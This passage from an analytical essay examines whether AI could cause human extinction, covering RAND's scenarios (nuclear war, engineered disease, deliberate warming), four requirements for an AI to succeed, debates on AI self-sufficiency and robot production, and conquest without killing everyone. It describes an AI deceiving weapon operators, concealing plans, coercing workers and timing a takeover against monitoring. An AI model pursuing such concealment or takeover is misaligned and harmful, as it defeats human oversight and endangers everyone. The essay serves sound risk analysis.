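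No number of failed scenarios could prove this hypothesis, though a single convincing one would refute it. The word "conclusively" makes it hard to refute, because the hypothesis still stands if a scenario might well kill everyone but nobody can show that it would. Someone could accept it and still believe that an AI would have a fair chance of causing extinction. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10 per cent. His team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers, so it did not produce one.

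### How many survivors are enough

Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but out of 8.2 billion people it would leave

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
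| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

To leave fewer than 5,000 people, a catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.99994 per cent of humanity.

The number of survivors matters less than where they are. If one person in 10,000 survives at random, a city of a million people has a hundred survivors and a town of 10,000 has one. Many of them would never find each other, and few would know how to farm. An island where all 5,000 inhabitants survived would have much better prospects than 5,000 strangers spread over five continents, because it would still have its families, boats and fields.

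*Extinction of the human species* describes what a catastrophe would have to do to end the species. It would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to either not learn about the threat or not respond to it in time. The paper treats these conditions as a real advantage for humans, but also describes some possible catastrophes as too large for people to currently avoid or defend against.

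A surviving population could also die out later. RAND's team points out that a small population without a functioning society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the initial catastrophe. The risk depends on how long the population stays small. Suppose that a group of a few thousand has a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each decade (an invented figure, since nobody has data on this). Its total risk is about 18 per cent if it recovers after 200 years, and about 63 per cent if it stays small for a thousand. Cappelen and colleagues would count a decline lasting thousands of years as a failure to survive, even if some people were left at the end.

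### Nuclear war

Nuclear explosions alone could not kill every human, even if an AI launched all the world's warheads. Nine countries have more than 12,000 between them. To reach everyone, each warhead would have to kill about 680,000 people, with no overlap. If the warheads were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each would have to destroy an area about the size of Jamaica.

The main dangers to people far from the explosions would be radioactive fallout and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Vermeer argues there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Even if an AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. His team concluded that some people would most likely survive.

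The comparison with the meteor shows that a nuclear winter would be milder than one event that caused mass extinction, but not how mild a winter has to be for humans to survive it. Still, people can fish, store food, and move to wherever crops still grow. Famine also becomes less deadly as the population falls, because stores that could not feed eight billion people for long might feed a few million for years.

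Other experts are less confident that people would survive. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that a commission of the medical journal The Lancet assessed 17 global health threats and gave two of them "extinction potential" this century, though it considered both unlikely. The two were nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including the use of AI to create biological weapons. The commission's view of nuclear war may be closer to RAND's than it looks, since RAND's team thought only that a war would probably leave survivors.

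An AI would also have to get the weapons launched. RAND's team considered three ways this could happen: a government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people with authority to launch, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes the team's judgement that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", and adds that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of command or if AI broke into it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) notes that RAND takes deception and unauthorised control seriously, and that RAND declines to call them existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

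RAND has two reasons for doubting that an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The first, the safeguards on those weapons, is much less durable, because a smarter AI might get past them or governments might relax them. The second is that there are too few warheads, and greater intelligence alone would not raise their number from 12,000 to a million. That limit would change only if countries built more weapons, as they have before. There were about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

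### Disease and isolated communities

RAND's team worried more about disease, because it spreads by itself and an attacker does not need a weapon for every town. Natural plagues have always left survivors, but the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help spread it quickly around the world.

Even then, the disease could kill only the people it reached. If r is the share of people who become infected, f is the share of infected people who die, and N is the population, then

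survivors = N × (1 − r × f)

Suppose a disease kills 99.99 per cent of the people it infects, and one person in a thousand avoids infection. In a population of 8.2 billion, about 820,000 people catch the disease and recover, while 8.2 million never catch it. Even if the attacker makes the disease kill everyone it infects, those 8.2 million survive. Once a disease is this deadly, an attacker can raise the death toll much further only by infecting more people.

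It is hard to make a disease reach everyone because people isolate themselves from epidemics. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population. Far more places would shut themselves off from a disease that was killing nearly everyone. Some people, such as winter crews at Antarctic research stations, are already cut off for months at a time. These survivors could also rebuild, since they would live together in working communities.

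Isolated people are safe only while they stay isolated. Many small communities depend on deliveries of fuel, medicine or food, so some would have to make contact with the outside world before the danger had passed. But an attacker seeking extinction would need every one of these communities to fail, or would have to seek out and kill those that did not. Vermeer calls this the key limitation. The ordinary economy would have collapsed by then, so an AI would have no human workers, power companies or airlines to help it find and attack remote settlements.

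RAND's team could not determine whether an engineered pandemic is a likely extinction risk, and The Sociable quotes their conclusion that "we cannot rule out the possibility". They add that a determined attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everybody. This would help most if each method reached people the others missed, because two methods that both struck large cities and spared remote islands would leave the same survivors.

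### What AI has added in the laboratory

Producing a pathogen designed on a computer still takes laboratory work, which relies on skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with this work. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

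For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who marked the results did not know which group each sample came from.

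Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI makes beginners worse, but the experiment found no large benefit either. In a survey, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. In mathematics, experts made the opposite mistake and expected too little from AI, as section 3 describes.

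The AI group did better on some narrower measures. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped beginners modestly, and is unlikely to have helped them enormously.

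Part of the trouble was that beginners couldn't tell good advice from bad. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and an expert would have caught many of these errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

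The comparison for the core tasks is weak because so few people completed them. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The trial's models are also several generations older than those Reilly and colleagues tested in 2026 on decisions from real laboratories. Stronger models might give fewer wrong answers, and robots could do the manual work in place of unskilled people. But the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the steps into a complete project.

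The trial also covers only the danger that AI might turn an untrained person into a capable attacker. An AI acting for itself could hire skilled people instead, perhaps without telling them what the work was for. The Observatory thinks RAND's team underrated this possibility when they assumed that an AI without human accomplices would need versatile robots. However, skilled people are more likely than beginners to notice something wrong with the work, and dividing it among many of them gives more people a chance to report it.

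In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked a request for one of its AI models to help with research that could have made a virus more harmful, according to ABC News. Scientists can also do such research to develop vaccines. A developer can block requests to a model it runs itself, but not requests to an open model that people run on their own computers.

### Heating the planet

RAND's team first dismissed ordinary climate change as a way to kill every human. If an AI sped up the release of carbon dioxide, many people might die, but others would move to cooler regions, even to the poles if necessary. Some industrial gases, however, trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, would leave nowhere on Earth where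 humans could live.

Isolation would not protect anyone from deliberate heating, because everyone shares the same atmosphere. An island that could escape a pandemic would still heat up. For this reason the report calls such heating "a true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification" of the team's hypothesis. It describes neither of the other two means this way.

Heating the planet deliberately would be hard to do unnoticed. Making 300 million tonnes of gas in ten years would mean producing about 82,000 tonnes every day. This would take a large industry, with suppliers, power stations and thousands of workers, and the gases would show up in measurements of the atmosphere. The planet would also take time to warm, so governments could find the factories and shut them down. *Extinction of the human species* sets three conditions. Deliberate heating could meet the first two but would have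 trouble meeting the third, that people fail to respond.

RAND's researchers say it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in any of this, and a government could in principle do the same without AI. Their finding shows that a physical means of extinction exists, which counts against the view that humans are too scattered to die out. It is much weaker evidence that AI makes extinction more likely. An AI that already ran most of the world's chemical industry and could keep inspectors away might well be able to do it, but an AI with that much control over the economy would already be close to a takeover.

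### Four things an AI would need

From the three cases, RAND's team derived four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction:

1. **The objective.** The AI would have to aim at extinction.
2. **Control of physical systems.** It would need access to whatever creates the threat, such as weapons, laboratories or factories.
3. **Persuasion and concealment.** It would have to get people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
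4. **Independence from people.** It would have to keep running after its human maintainers had died, so that it could finish off the survivors.

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer describes each scenario as immensely challenging to carry out and says none could happen by accident. He also considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to, and writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

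The first requirement is a motive, so it falls under section 1's question of whether an AI would try. The motive could also come from a person or group that wanted everyone dead, rather than from the AI. ABC News reports that in RAND's account of a biological attack, humans carry it out. Many AI researchers likewise worry most about people using AI against their enemies, though hardly anyone who attacks an enemy also wants to kill their own side.

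An AI could probably also cause extinction without intending to. In one well-known thought experiment, an AI that has nothing against people covers the Earth with paper clip factories and leaves them no room to live. RAND's team is right that nobody could secretly release hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas by mistake. But an AI that no longer had to hide could heat the planet as a by-product of pursuing another goal, just as people have warmed the climate without aiming to. Extinction would therefore require a deliberate objective if people could still stop the AI, but this is less clear if they could not.

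The other three requirements are probably not independent. An AI that is good at persuasion can persuade people to give it control of machines, and the machines can help it to run without people. Suppose an AI had a 20 per cent chance of meeting each requirement. If the chances were independent, it would have a less than 1 per cent chance of meeting all three, but if an AI that met one nearly always met the others, the chance would be close to 20 per cent. The last requirement, which section 6 covers, is probably the slowest to meet, because it needs an industrial economy as well as a capable mind.

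Vermeer opposes halting AI development, since people care about its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, and improving pandemic surveillance. Each measure would make one of the three means less effective, whoever tried to use it. They would do less against a means not on RAND's list.

### Means that nobody has thought of

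The Observatory objects that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. In its view, RAND's team tried to look inside the mind of something vastly smarter than themselves and predict what it would do. (It also argues that an AI could take control first and kill people later, at whatever pace it liked, which section 7 examines.)

History gives this objection some support. Someone listing possible means of extinction in 1900 could not have included nuclear weapons, because nobody yet knew that an atom's nucleus could be split. There are also candidates today that nobody can assess properly. Dockrill reports that the Lancet commission left out one hypothetical kind of artificial organism that might threaten extinction, because nobody has made it and it is too early to estimate the danger.

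A reader who replied to the Observatory was unpersuaded, arguing that any AI would have a limited set of tools, so the first step should be to name a strategy that RAND had missed. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that such doomsday arguments are science fiction and "just don't really hold water". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly, takes the danger seriously but concedes that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

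Asking for an example of a method that would kill every human is reasonable, but a failure to give one is weaker evidence than it seems that no such method exists. If only a superintelligence could think of the method, no human critic can supply it. A critic who did think of a new one would have good reason not to post it online.

The same features make the objection almost impossible to refute. Whatever list of means researchers examine, someone can say that a superintelligence would find another. The Observatory itself concedes that calculation could do little to prove or disprove such scenarios, and that much depends on which ones a person finds plausible. But evidence can still make the objection weaker or stronger. Let p be the chance that some further means exists, and d the chance that a search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the means exists falls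 to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 50 per cent. RAND's study was not designed to find new means, so its d was close to zero. If d was 2 per cent, the study lowers p only to 49.5 per cent, and the Observatory is right that it hardly bears on the matter. But suppose defenders used AI far more capable than today's to search for such means, and the search had a 60 per cent chance of finding any that existed. If it found nothing, p would fall to about 29 per cent. Further searches could lower p again, though never to zero, and only if the AI reported its findings honestly.

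Another reply is to look for obstacles that any means would face. A weapon can strike targets one at a time, as a bomb does, spread from victim to victim, as a disease does, or change surroundings that everyone shares, such as the atmosphere. A new weapon would probably work in one of these ways, so it would need, respectively, enough copies to cover the planet, a way into isolated communities, or an industry large enough to change the whole environment. Some people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules. If such machines copied themselves and spread, they would still have to cross the sea to reach an island that had closed its ports.

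This reply only partly answers the objection. Any new means of killing every human would have to meet demanding requirements, but some unknown technology could meet them much more easily than any that exists. How much this matters depends on how intelligent the AI is. An AI slightly better than the best human scientists would know roughly the means they know, and might find one or two they had overlooked, so RAND's three cases are a fair guide to how hard it would find causing extinction. For a superintelligence with years to do research and factories to build what it designed, the cases show only how hard extinction would be with the means people already understand.

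## Whether AI systems could outlive the people who maintain them

Researchers at RAND thought an AI could cause human extinction only if it could keep running after the people who maintained it had died. No AI system can do this today. People operate the power stations, repair the pumps that cool the chips, and make new chips when the old ones wear out. Forecasts of when machines could do all of this alone range from within a few years to never.

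### If everyone died tonight

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied in a post that both sides can lose a conflict, because in a world like the present one, an AI that killed everyone would destroy the system that keeps it running.

Electricity would probably fail within a day if nobody staffed the power stations, according to an estimate for North America in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* Una, an engineer who has spent many months in power-station control rooms, wrote it in answer to a reader of the newspaper column The Straight Dope.

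| Power station | Likely running time | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | nobody refills the bunkers or answers the alarms |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | a few days to a week | the controls need an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | days or weeks | a part fails |

The grid would fail before its most reliable power stations did. When one station shuts down, the voltage drops and automatic switches disconnect more of the network. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) compares this process to falling dominoes. In August 2003 a blackout shut down more than 265 power stations within a few hours, even though their operators were at work. Una guesses that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. At the time of that guess, coal supplied half of American electricity; it now supplies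 less than a fifth. Gas turbines need less attention than coal boilers, but their pipelines would still lose pressure within days.

Data centres have backup diesel generators, but similar generators at hospitals and military bases rarely last more than a day or two without someone to refuel and maintain them, according to National Geographic. Data centres also need constant cooling, because running chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If the pumps and fans stop, a data centre has to shut down within minutes.

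An AI that had prepared could last much longer. A small local grid with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls might run by itself for weeks, or possibly years. Una also thinks that operators with some warning could split the grid into independent islands, and that nuclear stations could then run for a year or more before needing new fuel. An AI that already controlled some power stations could make the same preparations.

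After that, the AI's hardware would start to wear out. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. Making a replacement starts with mining very pure quartz. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and other factories etch circuits onto them with some of the most intricate machines in the world. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are scattered across several continents, so the supply chain also needs ships, lorries, fuel and passable roads.

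One reader objected that the AI Impacts post overlooks obvious partial solutions because it doesn't consider what an AI trying to survive would do. One partial solution is to stockpile chips. An AI that ran on 1 per cent of the world's chips could keep the other 99 per cent as spares. Chips age slowly in storage, so it might not need a chip factory for decades. It would still need robots to fetch and fit the spares, and the robots would wear out too. A stockpile would therefore give the AI time to build its own industry, but the AI would need enough working robots at the start to build it.

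AI Impacts adds that an AI with long-term goals would want to test whether it could run the whole supply chain before depending on it to survive. People would notice an AI learning to make chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. But the AI would not have to hide its practice if companies were paying it to run their factories.

### What counts as self-sufficient

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed replacing arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" has arrived with a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population consists of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them. It could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

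Surviving indefinitely without people is a demanding standard. AI systems could at first run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but they would eventually have to build more chips and power stations. They would also have to find new materials when the old sources ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require science far beyond what humans know.

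Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would bring themselves down too (section 1). But an AI could outlive humanity without meeting her definition. For example, it could have enough spare parts to run for fifty years after killing everyone, and then break down. An AI therefore doesn't need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, only to gain from it over the long term.

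The milestone depends on both what AI can do and where people have put it to work. Suppose an AI could run every power station in the world by operating robots, but people still did the work. If everyone died, the AI might be unable to build and place its robots before the grid failed. Cotra considers this a useful feature of the definition, because she expects companies to hand over the work soon after AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the handover by more than a couple of years within the AI industry, which adopts new technology eagerly and can buy suppliers that move too slowly. Her argument is more convincing for chip designers than for mines, railways and power grids, which are more heavily regulated and have much older equipment.

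Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later set out a scale that continues well past self-sufficiency. It measures how much an industry's output would fall if all the people left. In farming, output would still fall by 100 per cent, because a combine harvester sits idle without a farmer. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce something by themselves, however slowly. They reach "parity" when an industry would lose more output without its AI than without its people. They reach "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can only slow a program down.

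Supremacy in AI production would cover everything from mines and power stations to finished chips. At that stage, people would be "worse than useless" at almost any physical task with a measurable result. An AI could survive human extinction much earlier, at roughly the point of adequacy, but its industry would then barely function without people. An AI pursuing rapid growth would therefore have a reason to keep them working for longer.

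### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated in Asterisk when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on robots that worked well but still spread slowly. In about 2020 he watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He saw no missing technology that would explain this, and suspects the causes were thin profits and the need for repairs and human help. Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99 per cent of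 situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the company would need to reach 99.99 per cent. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid robot that matches a human body to hundreds of millions of affordable ones.

Factories already make humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks their main weakness is the AI that controls them, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, so picking up something fragile is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could even record what a hand feels. She also gave the usual reply, that robots can use other senses instead,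 as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for the limits of cameras.

Robots may not need perfect hands. Lee himself suggests that if robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. That would help a planned transition more than a sudden one, because an AI that suddenly killed everyone would be left with machines built for human fingers.

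A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals a cut finger by itself. Lee thinks this difference explains why factories prefer simpler machines bolted to the floor, with a person to bring them parts and fix them. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job in this way and hire people to do the rest. An economy could become hugely more productive like this and still be unable to run without people.

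**Factory knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a certain machine from causing a certain fault.

Cotra replies that developers will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it could start out bad at the work and improve by trial and error. Her first reply seems more important, because Lee's thought experiment removes everyone who has ever worked in a chip factory but would leave any AI that had spent years working beside them. Whether that AI had learned enough would depend on how much of the work it had done itself, including the rare repairs.

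Lee isn't sure that chip makers would profit much from replacing their staff. They have probably automated most routine tasks already, and he doubts that a factory without people would run much faster. Cotra and Collier think the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply, and the United States lacks trained workers for new plants. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that a lack of expertise is the main obstacle to building them.

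Profit gives less reason to expect automation further up the supply chain. A chip factory uses thousands of materials and components, and some come from small firms with little incentive to automate. Cotra therefore expects general-purpose robots to do much of the work of supplying them, just as a single language model learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. If they don't, a few missing parts could stop the whole supply chain.

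Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work that led to microscopic, partly biological machines, and imagines AI eventually running inside machines that resemble bacteria, reproduce within hours and consist of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Making them would not require quartz mines or lithography machines. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably find some such method, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building a bird. Engineers can make aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but not one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

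The two forecasts differ largely because Cotra and Lee disagree about how much better thinking would speed up physical work. The mathematical results of 2026 support Cotra's view that AI will soon be clever enough, which Lee had not ruled out. They don't show that a cleverer AI could make a robot's elbow motor last longer, although it might well design a better one. The biological route is the hardest to put a date on, because it relies on inventions nobody has made and on cells that take time to grow. I therefore expect the robot route to be the better guide for AI only a little smarter than people.

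### From ten thousand robots to ten million

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. After n years they have made

total = 10,000 × (2^n − 1)

After ten years the total is 10.2 million. If every robot still works, the world has its ten million robots in the tenth year.

Robots that wear out make this slower. The table assumes that factories spread their production evenly over each year.

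| Working life of a robot | Year when ten million are working | Output needed to keep ten million working |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10th | 1 million a year |
| 1 year | 11th | 10 million a year |
| 1 month | 15th | 120 million a year |
| 1 week | 17th | 520 million a year |

A short working life adds surprisingly little time while output keeps doubling, because most of the robots are new anyway. But the one-week robots reach ten million only when factories are making 655 million a year, about seven times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. Output can't double forever, and once it levels off,

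working robots = yearly output × working life in years

If production leveled off at a million robots a year and each robot lasted ten years, there would be ten million robots ten years later. If each robot lasted only a year, there would never be more than a million, and if each lasted a week, never more than about 19,000.

Without people, the robots would also have to build their own replacements. Suppose, for illustration, that making one robot takes 1,000 hours of robot work, including everything from mining to manufacturing. A robot that breaks permanently after a week has worked at most 168 hours, too few to build a replacement, so the population shrinks. One that lasts a year can work up to 8,760 hours, enough to build eight others. Easy repairs would help as much as sturdier parts, since a robot that works for a week and then spends a day in the workshop is available seven days out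 of eight.

Actual production has already passed the starting point of this example. Worldwide installations of humanoid robots reached 16,000 in 2025, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Factories shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure. If output doubled every year after that, factories would have made ten million robots by the end of 2033.

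Forecasters expect somewhat slower growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts shipments of more than 510,000 a year by 2030, which would mean growth of about 79 per cent a year from 50,000 in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, and Counterpoint gives more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The disagreement matters little for long-range forecasts, because if output doubles every year, starting with 50% more robots brings every later total forward by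 only about seven months.

What the robots do matters more. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots between them. Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The rise has been rapid, which is some evidence for Cotra's forecast. But Lee also wanted to see robots become cheaper and easier to repair, and shipment figures don't measure price or ease of repair. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, told Global Times that building a prototype, producing it in quantity and maintaining it for years are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

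### How many people AI still needs

AI could become much less dependent on people long before it could do without them entirely. In Asterisk, Cotra suggests tracking how many people it would take to sustain a given population of AI systems. She guesses that today's systems would need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody has mapped the whole chain that sustains these systems, so she wants someone to count the people, machines and power stations it uses and repeat the count over time.

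Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people AI systems could depend on before they needed none. Cotra can imagine an AI civilisation with millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who would do the odd jobs that the robots could not. Lee thinks it would need far more people, because those jobs are spread over the whole planet. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, someone has to be there. Other people have to climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl under buildings to connect cables. A thousand people in one town could not do all this, however well an AI organised them.

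The skills of the people who maintain an AI matter as well as their number. An AI that relied on experienced chip engineers would have trouble replacing any who refused to work. But if the AI had all the necessary knowledge, it could direct almost anyone through a camera and an earpiece. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he doubts that people would put up with being directed this way.

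If AI systems needed only a few thousand people to maintain them, an AI might be able to recruit or coerce that many and kill nearly everyone else. Tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries could hardly help it do so without someone raising the alarm, and a strike by a small fraction of them could stop the supply of chips. A few thousand people would be no more than the staff of one large factory. Some might help willingly, and the AI could threaten or deceive the rest.

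Humanity would not be extinct while the survivors lived, at least for a while. As section 5 explains, a few thousand people living together might be enough to revive the species. But an AI that controlled their food and movements could prevent that, and could let them die once it had robots to replace them. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) similarly predicts that machines settling in space would become independent in stages. In its account, early settlements rely on Earth for precision components and replacement parts, and make more of these themselves over time. An AI might also rule for a long time while still depending on human workers (see section 7).

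### When dependence would not protect people

Dependence can protect people even from AI that never thinks about its own survival. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model humans and AI as two populations that affect each other's growth. Now and then a shock, such as a failure in shared infrastructure, hits every copy of an AI system at once. If only humans can repair the damage, a shrinking human population makes each shock more destructive to the AI. The AI population falls, it does less harm, and the human population never dwindles to zero. If human repairs stopped completely, the chance of the AI dying out within one human generation would be at least

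1 − (1 − p)^M

Here p is the chance of a shock in each generation of AI, and M is the number of AI generations in one human generation. With a 10 per cent chance of a shock and twenty AI generations, this comes to 88 per cent.

The protection can disappear once AI can repair itself. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, giving AI some ability to repair itself, and humans won the race within ten generations in 52 per cent of them. In one run, five early shocks held the AI back and the human population grew. In another, the AI suffered only one early shock and the human population declined towards zero. The model describes populations that change over generations, so it does not apply to an AI that could kill everyone in a week, before any shock had weakened it.

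An AI that did want to survive might still kill everyone before it could maintain itself without people. Suppose that if it acts now, it has a 30 per cent chance of surviving by rebuilding industry from stockpiles. If it waits until it is self-sufficient, it will survive unless people discover its plans and shut it down first, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Waiting is better at those odds, but acting now is better if the chance of discovery is 80 per cent. Close monitoring therefore makes a takeover harder, but it can also give an AI that is already able to kill everyone a reason to act sooner.

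An AI that was indifferent to its own survival would have no reason to wait until it could manage without people. AI Impacts points out that some humans kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do the same. AI Impacts considers this less likely than killing for power, because an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources. This argument applies to AI that kills people because they are in its way, but not to AI whose goal is to kill people, perhaps because a person gave it that goal, or to AI that wrongly believes it can manage alone.

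Even an AI indifferent to its own survival would have to keep running until it had done enough to kill everyone. If it had to hunt down isolated communities one by one, it would need power, machines and repairs for months or years. Heating the planet with industrial gases would require less, because the gases would keep trapping heat whether or not any AI was still running. The AI would have to last only until it had released enough gas, and for most of that time people would still be alive to run the power stations.

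## Taking control without killing everyone first

An AI might be able to rule people while still needing them to run its power stations. The Existential Risk Observatory bases much of its criticism of RAND on this possibility, because RAND's team looked only for ways to kill everyone (section 5). People who seize power rarely kill all their new subjects. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, and most people then obey. If an AI gained control that people could not reverse, it could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time.

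### The surrender of the Netherlands

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The raid killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. The share who died was

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. Killing everyone would be vastly harder, as section 5 explains.

The 1,150 deaths are a misleading measure of what conquest takes, and they leave out the soldiers who died in the fighting. When the bombers came, the German army had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and already held part of Rotterdam. Germany also threatened to bomb Utrecht, and the Dutch could not have prevented it. The example shows how few people an overwhelmingly strong attacker may have to kill at the end of a campaign, but it doesn't explain how an AI would become that strong.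 Attackers without an army get a different response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, the United States went to war.

Germany also failed to keep control of the Netherlands. The Dutch government escaped to London, and Allied armies freed the country within five years. An AI that conquered one country would still have to deal with every other power that could drive it out.

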